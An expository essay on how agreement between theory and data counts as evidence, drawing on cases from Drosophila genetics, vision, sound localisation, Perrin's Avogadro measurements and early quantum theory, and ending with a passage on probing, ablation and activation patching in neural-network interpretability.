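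Sturtevant made his map entirely by counting flies. Morgan and Bridges conceded that they could not tell from breeding data how chromosomes exchange pieces, although microscopists had seen paired chromosomes twist around each other. In 1931, Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock supplied visible evidence of the exchange, using maize chromosomes with recognisable ends. Plants that inherited a new combination of traits also inherited a chromosome with a new combination of ends.

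Until then, support for the theory came from its predictions of unusual results in breeding experiments. Some female flies had only half as many sons as daughters. Morgan's group proposed that one of their X chromosomes carried a "lethal" factor, which killed every son who received it. They also found three females with almost no sons, and inferred that each had two different lethal factors, one on each X. A female with one lethal factor should pass it to half her daughters, who would then have too few sons themselves. If a female had two, nearly all her daughters should have too few sons, because each must inherit one of the damaged chromosomes. Breeding tests confirmed this prediction in all three cases.

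### Bridges's exceptional flies

Calvin Bridges, another member of Morgan's laboratory, found a more direct test of the chromosome theory in flies that broke the rules of inheritance. Vermilion eye colour is recessive, and its factor lies on the X chromosome. If a vermilion female mates with a normal male, every son should have vermilion eyes and every daughter normal ones. But occasionally a daughter has vermilion eyes like her mother, or a son has normal eyes like his father. *Picturing Inheritance 1916*, in the magazine The Scientist, puts the rate at about one in 1,600 females.

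These flies could have been evidence against the theory. Bridges instead supposed that the mother's two X chromosomes had occasionally failed to separate, leaving the egg with both or neither. He called this non-disjunction.

| Mother's egg | With an X sperm | With a Y sperm |
|---|---|---|
| One X (the usual case) | XX, daughter with normal eyes | XY, son with vermilion eyes |
| Two X chromosomes | XXX, rarely survives | XXY, daughter with vermilion eyes |
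| No X | X only, son with normal eyes | Y only, dies |

This explanation could be tested under a microscope, because it implied that each exceptional daughter had a Y chromosome, which females normally lack. Bridges examined the cells of such flies and, according to The Scientist, always found two X chromosomes and a Y.

He could also predict an extra chromosome in flies that looked normal. An XXY female usually puts one X in one egg and an X and a Y in another, so about half of her ordinary daughters should also be XXY, though their eye colour doesn't show it. Sometimes both X chromosomes go to the same egg, so she should regularly produce exceptional offspring, and she does at a rate of about 4 per cent. Morgan and Bridges report that the microscope revealed XXY females in the expected classes and proportions.

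Bridges published the full evidence in his doctoral thesis, which became the first paper in the first issue of the journal *Genetics* (Ganetzky and Hawley, 2015, *The Centenary of GENETICS*). His test was independent because he selected flies by eye colour and then counted their chromosomes, and a mistake about a fly's eye colour could not give it an extra chromosome. The test also went beyond matching four groups to four chromosomes, because an accident to one chromosome changed the inheritance of exactly the characters assigned to it.

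The exceptional flies also showed how chromosomes determine sex in *Drosophila*. Normal males have one X and one Y, so either the Y or the lack of a second X could make them male. XXY flies are female and flies with a single X and no Y are male, so the number of X chromosomes determines sex. (Males without a Y are sterile, so the Y is needed for fertility.) Humans have the same XX and XY pattern, but a person with two X chromosomes and a Y is male, so the same pattern can come from different mechanisms.

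### Counting quanta at the threshold of vision

Rods are the light-sensitive cells in the retina that work in near darkness. Light comes in indivisible packets called quanta, or photons. In *Energy, Quanta, and Vision*, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) worked out how many quanta it takes to make a rod respond, before anyone could record a rod's response.

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne showed observers in the dark a small spot of blue-green light for a thousandth of a second. The spot fell on a part of the retina with many rods, 20 degrees from the centre. They repeated the flash at several intensities and noted how often each observer saw it. They defined the threshold as the intensity that an observer saw 60 per cent of the time. At that intensity, between 54 and 148 quanta reached the eye.

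Most of these quanta never affect a rod. The cornea reflects 4 per cent of the light, the interior of the eye absorbs about half of the rest, and at least 80 per cent of what reaches the retina passes straight through it. So

quanta absorbed by rods = quanta at the eye × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2

which gives 5 for the most sensitive observer and 14 for the least. These are upper limits, because more than 80 per cent of the light might pass through the retina.

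Hecht and colleagues then estimated the number in a different way, from the shape of the curve that relates seeing to intensity. A flash of fixed intensity doesn't deliver the same number of quanta every time. If the rods absorb a quanta on average, the number on any one trial follows the Poisson distribution, the usual rule for independent random events. The probability of exactly k is e^(−a) a^k / k!. Suppose the observer sees the flash whenever the rods absorb at least n quanta. Then

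P(seeing) = 1 − e^(−a) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

Researchers can use the formula to find n without knowing how much light the eye loses. If a is an unknown fraction of the intensity, that fraction moves the whole curve left or right on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its steepness, which depends only on n. For the rate of seeing to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the flash would have to become 22 times as bright if n were 1, but only three times as bright if n were 6. The observers' curves fitted values of n from 5 to 8.

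The two calculations use the same observers and flashes, but they could be wrong for different reasons. An error in estimating how much light is lost in the eye would change the 5 to 14 range but not the 5 to 8 range. If an observer's sensitivity varied from one flash to the next, the curve would become shallower and the estimate of n too low, whereas the calculation from light losses gives an upper limit. The overlap between the two ranges is therefore good evidence that n is small.

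Hecht and colleagues estimated that the spot of light covered about 500 rods. If seven quanta land on 500 rods at random, the chance that any rod gets two is only about 4 per cent. Yet observers saw the flash 60 per cent of the time, so one quantum must be enough to make a rod respond. In *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors to signal single photons*, Pugh (2018) uses later counts of rod density to put the number under the spot at about 240. The chance of a double hit is then about 8 or 9 per cent, still far below 60 per cent.

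The formula does not allow for false alarms. With no light, a is zero and the observer should never report a flash. From the 1950s Horace Barlow and others argued that the retina produces some signals in complete darkness, and that an observer has to choose how strong a signal to accept. Pugh describes later experiments in which observers who also reported faint or doubtful sensations could detect flashes with a third of the energy or less, but gave more false alarms. The 5 to 8 quanta therefore partly measure how cautious the observers were. In a 2016 experiment, people chose which of two intervals contained a single photon. They were right in 51.6 per cent of 2,420 trials, barely a statistically significant difference from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These results changed the meaning of n but not the conclusion about single rods.

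### Recordings from single rods

Baylor, Lamb and Yau tested that conclusion directly on rod cells in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons* (1979). They drew the light-sensitive end of a toad's rod into a fine glass tube and measured the electric current through its membrane during repeated, very dim flashes of the same intensity. Sometimes the current didn't change, and sometimes it changed by about 1 picoampere (a millionth of a millionth of an ampere), roughly 5 per cent of the current that flows in darkness. Responses clustered around these two values, as expected if a rod absorbs either no quantum or one.

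To show that one quantum caused each response, Baylor and colleagues varied the intensity. The formula for human observers applies here with n = 1:

P(response) = 1 − e^(−a)

For very dim flashes this is nearly equal to a, so doubling the light should double the number of responses. If a rod needed two quanta, doubling the light would roughly quadruple the number. The responses followed the curve for one quantum. The size of a single response also stayed the same at wavelengths from 420 to 700 nanometres, although the rod's sensitivity varied by a factor of 100,000 over that range. Wavelength affects the chance that a rod absorbs a quantum, but not how the rod responds once it has.

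The recordings also corrected a detail by showing that only about half of the absorbed quanta produced a response. If the same is true of human rods, the 5 to 14 absorbed quanta correspond to only about 3 to 7 rod signals, which overlap less with the 5 to 8 estimated from the shape of the curve. Toad rods are only a rough guide to human ones, but researchers later recorded responses to single quanta in monkeys and mice too.

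Rods also produce false signals. Pugh reports that in darkness, a primate rod produces a response indistinguishable from a real one about 0.006 times a second. That is roughly one every three minutes, but 500 rods together would produce three a second. If one such signal were enough for a person to see a flash, people would see flashes constantly, which is a good reason for the brain to require several. The experiments on people had suggested noise of this kind, and the recordings identified a source.

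### Jeffress's delay lines

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. People and many other animals use this difference in arrival time to help locate sounds. Even a sound directly to one side takes only about 0.6 or 0.7 milliseconds longer to reach a person's far ear, and listeners can detect differences of a few tens of microseconds (millionths of a second), according to *A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex* (2018).

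In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such differences. Its delay lines are nerve fibres of different lengths, which take different times to carry a signal, and its coincidence detectors are neurons that respond most strongly when signals from the two ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 300 microseconds before the right, the two signals arrive together at a neuron whose fibre from the left ear takes 300 microseconds longer than its fibre from the right. A row of neurons with different delays forms a map of directions, and the most active neuron indicates the sound's direction.

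In mathematical terms, a neuron with internal delay τ compares the signal L from the left ear with the signal R from the right:

response(τ) = average over time of L(t − τ) × R(t)

If the sound reaches the right ear d microseconds later, R(t) equals L(t − d), and the response is greatest when τ = d. Models based on this calculation, a cross-correlation, predicted many results of human hearing experiments, which made the delay-line theory more persuasive before anyone had found the circuit.

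Jeffress's theory led researchers to a specific anatomical arrangement in the barn owl, which hunts by sound. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported in 1990 that fibres from the owl's two ears enter a brainstem structure, the nucleus laminaris, from opposite sides. Each ear's signals arrive later the farther they travel across it, so neurons at different depths receive different combinations of delays, much as Jeffress had proposed.

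### The same ability in rodents

According to *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (2022), nobody has found a similar arrangement of delay lines in mammals. Recordings from neurons also do not match the predictions of Jeffress's theory. A neuron's best delay is the time difference it responds to most strongly. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* (2014) explains that, under Jeffress's theory, best delays should fall within the range that the animal's head can produce, and usually cluster around zero.

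In guinea pigs, however, David McAlpine and colleagues found in 2001 that the best delays in each half of the brain were centred on about one-eighth of a sound wave's cycle. For a 500-hertz tone, whose cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, that is about 250 microseconds. A small rodent's head is too narrow to delay a sound by that much between the ears, so real sounds never produce the delay that many of the neurons respond to most strongly.

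Such neurons can't serve as markers on a map, but they can still carry precise information. A small change in the sound's direction barely alters a neuron's response near its peak, where the curve is almost flat, but alters it much more on the slope. Suppose the response to the 500-hertz tone follows a cosine wave, and the sound moves from straight ahead to a point where it reaches one ear 20 microseconds before the other. The response then changes about 20 times as much in a neuron with a best delay of 250 microseconds as in one with a best delay of zero. McAlpine and colleagues proposed that the brain compares the overall activity of two broad groups of neurons, one in each hemisphere, instead of identifying the most active neuron in a row.

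The source of the delay is also in dispute. In mammals, neurons in a part of the brainstem called the medial superior olive compare the signals from the two ears. *Coincidence detection in the medial superior olive* (2014) describes how these neurons receive both excitatory signals and inhibitory ones, which suppress their activity. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked the inhibition in gerbils with a drug, and the best delays moved to around zero. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition, rather than the length of the nerve fibres, sets the best delay. But in 2015 Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside gerbil neurons and traced the delay largely to the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Both groups accept that the neurons detect coincidences, so that part of Jeffress's model seems secure in mammals, though his explanation of the delay does not.

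There may be a reason that owls and rodents differ. Owls use timing at much higher frequencies, where a cycle is shorter and a neuron's response is more sharply tuned to one delay. *Microseconds Matter* (2010) argues that a map like Jeffress's is efficient when tuning is sharp and the head produces a wide range of time differences. With the broad tuning typical of low frequencies, the slopes of the tuning curves are more informative than their peaks. If so, an animal's ability to locate sounds would not be enough to predict which code it uses, but frequency and head size would help.

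Humans are the hardest case because researchers can't routinely record from single neurons in the human brainstem. The main evidence comes from listening experiments, including those on binaural unmasking, in which people hear a tone through noise more easily when the time difference between the ears is not the same for the tone as for the noise. Cross-correlation models explained results of this kind, which counted in favour of delay lines. The 2022 paper on the two-channel code showed that a model with just two broad channels can also account for binaural unmasking, so the effect no longer favours Jeffress's map over its rival.

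## When agreement between a theory and a regularity is evidence

The results on binaural unmasking stopped being evidence for Jeffress's delay lines once researchers learned that such results were likely even if the human brain has no delay lines. How strongly an agreement supports a theory depends on how likely the agreement would be if the theory were false. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, gives the exact relation.

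### The odds calculation

The odds on an explanation are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. After a test, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(result if the explanation is true) / P(result if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A match between an explanation and a regularity supports the explanation to the extent that the match would be unlikely if the explanation were false. If the match is equally likely whether the explanation is true or false, the ratio is 1, and even an exact match leaves the odds unchanged.

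Suppose an explanation starts with odds of 1 to 4 and faces two tests. If it is true it always passes, and if it is false it passes each test with probability 0.2. Passing the first test multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5, which makes them 5 to 4, or 56 per cent. If the tests are independent, a false explanation passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so

likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.04 = 25

new odds = (1/4) × 25 = 25 to 4, or 86 per cent

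But if both tests rely on the same faulty instrument, any false explanation that passes the first might also pass the second. In that case, a false explanation still has a 0.2 probability of passing both, so the ratio remains 5 and the probability that the explanation is true remains 56 per cent. Eight more tests of the same kind wouldn't change it. Most real pairs of tests fall between this case and full independence. If a false explanation that has passed the first test has a 60 per cent chance of passing the second, the ratio is 1/(0.2 × 0.6) = 8.3, and the probability that the explanation is true is 68 per cent.

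In this calculation, "independent" means only that passing one test doesn't make a false explanation more likely to pass the other. The results of two good tests will usually still be correlated, because a true explanation passes both.

In practice, a true explanation can fail a test because of a mistake elsewhere, such as a badly made instrument. If a true explanation passes 90 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, and lowers a prior probability of 20 per cent to about 3 per cent instead of to zero. A more serious difficulty is that the probability of a match if the explanation is false depends on all the rival explanations, including those nobody has thought of. Astronomers who attributed the Pickering lines to hydrogen had not considered ionised helium, so they greatly underestimated how easily the same pattern could arise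 without hydrogen.

### Four kinds of independence

Tests can share errors through their data, their methods, their assumptions or the people who carry them out.

Data are independent of an explanation if they were not used to build it or to test it earlier. Data can also be partly independent, as when new sentences come from the old name-completion templates.

Independence of method means using a different instrument or procedure, as Bridges did when he checked his breeding results under a microscope.

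Every measurement also relies on background assumptions, and two measurements can share them even when they use different apparatus. Conversely, Hecht and colleagues made two estimates from the same flashes using different assumptions.

Investigators are independent if they don't know each other's results. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, calls this "genetic independence". Somebody who knows the expected answer may search for mistakes until their result matches it, and then stop. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment with the same equipment usually has independent data and investigators, but it would repeat any error in the method or assumptions.

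### Consilience, robustness and use-novelty

Philosophers have proposed several signs that an agreement is more than luck. One, which the nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell called "consilience of inductions", is that an explanation drawn from one class of facts also explains a quite different class. His main example was Newton's theory of gravity, which came from the motions of the planets and the Moon but also explained the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis.

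According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such coincidences impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Mill was too dismissive, since a surprising match does make a theory more likely to be true, but Whewell was wrong to treat chance as the only alternative to truth. A false theory may have enough in common with the true one to explain both classes of facts. Whewell's other favourite example was the theory that light consists of waves in an ether, a material filling all space. Physicists later gave up the ether but still described light as waves.

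In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt defined a related idea, robustness. A thing is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, whereas Whewell's consilience concerns how much one theory explains. The main objection to robustness is that independence is hard to establish. Methods that look separate may share an unnoticed assumption, in which case the ratio is nearer 5 than 25. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga adds that different methods often disagree, and that the idea of robustness gives no rule for weighing mixed results.

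A fact is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed that such facts count for more as evidence. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit precesses faster than Newtonian gravity predicts, but it would be odd if knowing this earlier made the extra 43 arcseconds per century worthless as evidence for Einstein's theory in 1915.

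The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that makes the idea plausible. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last. The second person's prediction of heads is far more believable. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some method, whereas anyone can recite results they have just seen.

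Jarrett Leplin objects that this makes the strength of the evidence depend on the theorist's state of mind, since two people could propose the same theory, one with the fact in mind and one without. His point is fair, but the theorist's intentions matter mainly as a clue to how easily the theory could have been made to fit. Newcomb could choose an exponent for gravity that gave Mercury's motion, and could have done so just as easily if the discrepancy had been 30 or 60 arcseconds. Einstein's final theory had nothing he could adjust to fit Mercury's motion, whatever he had in mind.

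Facts used to build a hypothesis can still support it, as Colin Howson showed with an urn of black and white tickets. If 30 per cent of a large number of random draws are black, that result suggests the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black, and is also good evidence for it. However, the result is no evidence that the draws were random, which the estimate assumes. If 50 per cent had been black, the estimate would have changed but the assumption would have stayed the same.

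### Perrin and Avogadro's number

In the early twentieth century, scientists still disagreed about whether atoms and molecules exist. The French physicist Jean Perrin is widely credited with ending the dispute by measuring Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in about 18 grams of water. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

By 1901 Perrin had recognised the problem of use-novelty, though not by that name. The kinetic theory explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules and gave a rough value for N. As Coko recounts, Perrin did not find this remarkable, because physicists had built the theory to explain those facts. He thought similar values of N from quite different phenomena would be much better evidence.

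His own measurements used Brownian movement, the ceaseless irregular motion of microscopic grains in a liquid. If collisions with molecules cause it, the grains should spread out under gravity as the molecules of the air do, with fewer of them higher up. Air thins to half its density over about 5.5 kilometres. Grains 0.4 micrometres across and a fifth denser than water should thin to half over about 0.04 millimetres, because each one, allowing for its buoyancy, weighs roughly 130 million times as much as an air molecule. An experimenter who can count the grains at different heights and work out what one weighs can therefore weigh a molecule. In symbols,

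N = RT ln(c₁/c₂) / (mgh)

where c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart, m is the mass of a grain minus that of the liquid it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature.

Perrin's first value for Avogadro's number, in 1908, was 6.7 × 10²³. By October he had made three series of measurements with grains of different sizes, which gave 7.05 × 10²³. Other physicists had meanwhile calculated the number from electricity, radiation and radioactivity.

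| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 7 |
| Charge of the electron (Cavendish Laboratory) | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| Heat radiation (Planck) | 6.1 |
| Heat radiation (Lorentz) | 7.7 |
| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | 6.2 to 7.7 |
| Height of Brownian grains (Perrin, 1908) | 7.05 |
| Displacement of Brownian grains (Perrin, 1909) | 7.05 |

These values agree only roughly, but they could have differed far more. Suppose that a method based on a false assumption could give any answer across ten powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Its answer would fall between 4.3 and 9.6 × 10²³ about 3.5 per cent of the time. Three such methods would all give answers in that range about once in 24,000 times if their errors were independent, and about once in 29 times if they shared the same error. The choice of ten powers is arbitrary, but the two figures would differ greatly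 for any reasonable choice.

Perrin's case also had all four kinds of independence. The data, instruments and background theories differed from one phenomenon to the next. Most of the investigators had worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, and Perrin remarked that this was lucky, because it ruled out the suspicion that they had adjusted their figures to agree.

The last row of the table began as a disagreement. In 1905 Einstein had calculated how far molecular collisions should carry a grain in a given time:

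average squared displacement = RTt / (3πNηa)

Here t is the time, η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the radius of the grain. Max Seddig, The Svedberg and Victor Henri all tried to verify the formula and failed. Seddig blamed his own method, but Henri concluded that the formula did not hold for his grains. Some physicists took Henri's result to suggest that electrical forces were also driving the motion. Perrin at first thought Einstein had made a mistake. He then made the measurement himself, using grains whose size he already knew from the height experiments. About 3,000 recorded displacements gave 7.05 × 10²³ again.

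Perrin's two figures agree exactly, but both are 17 per cent above the modern value, whereas Planck's is only about 1 per cent above. Both experiments used the same grains and relied on Stokes' law, a formula for the drag on a small sphere in a liquid, so the same error could have affected both. The two figures are good evidence that molecular motion drives the grains, but their agreement to three digits did not mean that the value was that accurate.

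Philosophers disagree about what the other determinations added. Robert Hudson argues that Perrin trusted the height experiment and used it to check the rest, so everything depended on one reliable method. Coko replies that the height experiment itself relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that the gas laws apply to visible grains, and that only agreement with unrelated methods could justify them. The table supports Coko, since the height experiment would have been a poor standard for the other values. Separately, van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, rejects the usual view that Perrin established that atoms are real. According to Coko's summary, van Fraassen credits Perrin with the smaller achievement of giving the kinetic theory a measured value for one of its most important quantities.

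### The Titius–Bode rule

In the 1760s and 1770s two German astronomers, Johann Titius and Johann Bode, publicised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance it is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The rule fitted the six known planets well but left a gap at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap in 1801.

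| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | 4% |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |

The distances of Uranus and Ceres were use-novel evidence for the Titius-Bode rule, because nobody had used them to build it. The rule clearly failed for Neptune, found in 1846, whose distance it got wrong by 29 per cent.

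With hindsight, the earlier successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. Asteroids fill a broad belt from about 2.1 to 3.3 astronomical units, so any prediction in that range would have matched one, though not necessarily the largest. Uranus was a more surprising success, but people have tried many numerical patterns on the planets and soon forgotten those that failed, so a match by chance was more likely than if Titius and Bode had tested the only candidate. The prior odds were also low, because nobody could name a cause that would make the distances double. Without a proposed cause, astronomers could test the rule only against more distances, and new planets are rare. The rule also affected the search for Neptune. Leverrier and Adams both assumed a distance close to the rule's figure, so they overestimated the planet's mass, because a planet that far away would need more mass than Neptune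 has to disturb Uranus as much.

### Drude's electron gas

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is about the same for different metals at the same temperature, and Ludvig Lorenz later found that this ratio is proportional to absolute temperature. Dividing the ratio by the temperature gives a constant of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units.

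Paul Drude tried to explain this in 1900 by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas. If an electron travels for an average time τ between collisions, then

heat conductivity = (1/3) × heat capacity × mean squared speed × τ

electrical conductivity = ne²τ / m

where n is the number of electrons in a unit volume, e and m are an electron's charge and mass, and the heat capacity is that of the electrons in a unit volume. Dividing the first by the second removes τ, which Drude could not measure. For an ordinary gas the heat capacity is (3/2)nk and the mean squared speed is 3kT/m, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The result is

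heat conductivity / (electrical conductivity × T) = (3/2)(k/e)² = 1.11 × 10⁻⁸

Drude also mistakenly halved the electrical conductivity, which gave him a constant of 2.22 × 10⁻⁸, within about 10 per cent of the measured value.

Quantum mechanics allows only one electron in each state, so most electrons in a metal have no free state nearby and can't absorb a little extra heat. Those that carry the heat also move much faster than particles in an ordinary gas would. In copper at room temperature, Drude's heat capacity is about 80 times too large and his mean squared speed about 180 times too small. These errors mostly cancel when multiplied, so his result would have been only 2.2 times too small, and his slip nearly corrected for that.

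Measuring heat capacity by itself revealed the problem. In Drude's theory, electrons should add about 12.5 joules per mole per degree to the 25 that come from the vibrating atoms, but the measured total for ordinary metals is about 25. Measuring the same ratio in more metals, or at other temperatures near room temperature, could not have revealed the problem, because both errors change with the metal and the temperature in ways that still cancel. In 1927 Arnold Sommerfeld recalculated the ratio with the quantum rules and got (π²/3)(k/e)² = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸, with the electrons contributing almost nothing to the heat capacity.

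### Sommerfeld's fine structure

Sommerfeld himself had earlier published a formula that was exactly right for reasons that physicists still dispute. Under high resolution, a line in hydrogen's spectrum is a cluster of closer lines, called its fine structure. The red line, for instance, is mainly a pair about 0.015 nanometres apart. In 1916 Sommerfeld explained this by letting Bohr's electron move in ellipses and applying Einstein's special relativity, under which the electron's mass grows with its speed. Each ellipse then turns slowly, much as Mercury's orbit does, and its energy shifts slightly. The permitted energies are

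E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z² / (p + √(q² − α²Z²))²)

where c is the speed of light, Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen, 2 for helium), α is a constant of about 1/137, and p and q are whole numbers that fix the size and shape of the orbit.

Friedrich Paschen's measurements on ionised helium, where the energy splitting is sixteen times as large as in hydrogen, seemed to confirm Sommerfeld's formula. In 1928 Charles Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Paul Dirac's new relativistic equation for the electron. Dirac's theory has no orbits, and its electron has spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld's theory lacked. Darwin and Gordon still obtained exactly Sommerfeld's formula, a coincidence that *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld* (2025) calls astonishing.

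One explanation is that Sommerfeld made two errors that cancelled, as Drude did. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, describes calculations by Stefan Keppeler in which leaving out spin exactly offsets a missing half-unit in Sommerfeld's rule for permitted orbits. Vickers objects that Keppeler's partly classical approximation treats spin as a separate ingredient, whereas nobody can remove spin from Dirac's equation to see what difference it makes. He argues instead that Sommerfeld's and Dirac's theories share a mathematical structure, and that the turning of the orbit in Sommerfeld's theory has the same role as spin in Dirac's.

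Vickers also points out that several different sets of assumptions give the same energies. Without relativity, for example, the energies don't change if the missing half-units are added, or if an ellipse changes shape but keeps the same long axis. A wrong theory therefore had a better chance of giving the right formula than the formula's precision suggests, so the likelihood ratio was smaller.

More precise energy measurements would not have exposed the lack of spin, because both theories gave the same energies. The faults appeared in the predictions of which spectral lines occur. A line requires an electron to drop from one energy level to another, and physicists needed an extra rule for which drops are possible. Vickers cites the historian Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in this rule, none of which fitted all the observations.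 Samuel Goudsmit recalls in *The discovery of the electron spin* that Paschen's helium measurements, the main confirmation of the theory, plainly included a line that the theory forbade.

Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit (1926), in *Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra*, proposed that spin leaves the energy levels unchanged but changes which drops between them can happen, so the forbidden line is expected. Spin also explained how lines split in a magnetic field. Without spin, every line should split in the same simple way, but many don't.

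Yet the new theory was at first less accurate than Sommerfeld's on the fine structure, the measurement that had made his theory famous. To explain the magnetic splitting, Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had to assume that an electron's spin produces twice as much magnetism per unit of angular momentum as its orbital motion does. With that assumption, their preliminary calculation gave a spin splitting of the levels twice as large as the one observed. For a few months, anyone who judged the two theories only by the size of the fine structure would have preferred the one without spin. Later in 1926, Llewellyn Thomas removed the factor of two by including a relativistic effect that the calculation had left out.

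## What experiments inside a network can establish

Sommerfeld's theory left out electron spin but still gave the right energies for hydrogen, so nobody could have found the omission by measuring those energies more precisely. Anyone who studies only a neural network's outputs can be misled in the same way. But researchers can read every activation inside a network, change any of them, and rerun it as often as they like. The several standard tests that do this are described below, roughly from weakest to strongest, though even the strongest fails to rule out some wrong explanations.

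### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers record a language model's activations on many requests and label each request by whether the model refused it. If a probe trained on this data predicts refusals on new requests, the activations it uses contain information about refusal.

The network may still not use that information. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, points out that an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The probe would then be accurate even if the refusal depended on a different part of the network.

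Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that experimenters can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Language models also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. Without causal evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects, the probe can still be a useful predictor of behaviour, but it can't show how the behaviour arises.

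### Ablation

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers can remove the component's contribution. They can set its output to zero, fix it at its average, or replace it with the component's output on a randomly chosen input (resampling).

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It said that people who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well if the component's output were zero, a value that later layers may never have received before. Resampling keeps the output within its usual range but breaks its connection with the current input.

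If replacing a component lowers performance, the behaviour depends on that component, at least under that kind of replacement. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence it, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy it, the song recovers. Sudden silencing seems to disrupt other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, which makes the silenced region look more important than it is.

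Ablating a component of a neural network often understates its importance, because later components partly compensate for the loss. The amount of compensation varies from one input to another. In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Mover Heads compensate so well that ablation alone would make the heads that normally supply the answer seem almost irrelevant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "overdetermination" for cases where several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone. If two attention heads can do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The choice of values that replace a removed component's output can also distort the score of the remaining circuit.

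### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another, usually one that differs in a single respect. For name completion, the experimenter might pair the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink with the same sentence in which Mary is the giver. "Mary" is the right answer to the first and "John" to the second. The experimenter runs the second sentence, but gives one component its activation from the first. In the notation of Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the effect of component k is

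Δ(k) = F(second input, with k's activation from the first) − F(second input)

where F is any measure of the output. Suppose F is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", and that it is 3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second. If patching one head raises the second score to 1, the effect is 4, or two-thirds of the difference between the sentences. The head therefore carries much of the information about who gave the drink. Ablation would also have removed whatever the head contributes to both sentences, so patching is the more specific test.

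A large effect shows that changing this component is enough to shift the output on these inputs, but not that the component is necessary, because another route might carry the same information. Lan and colleagues add that the ranking of components can change with the choice of the second input, or with a switch from logits to probabilities. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction within the activations, instead of a whole component, can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

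Researchers often combine the components with large effects into a circuit. Lan and colleagues say that they should then check that each one is needed, which means that for every component k in the circuit,

mismatch between the model and the circuit without k > mismatch between the model and the whole circuit

Published circuits don't always come close to this ideal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports statistical tests of several circuits. For two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

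### Interchange interventions

If an explanation specifies an algorithm, it implies exactly what each patch should do to the output. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a "base" input while replacing some of its activations with those from a "source" input. The network's output should match what the algorithm produces on the base input when the corresponding variable is set to its value on the source input.

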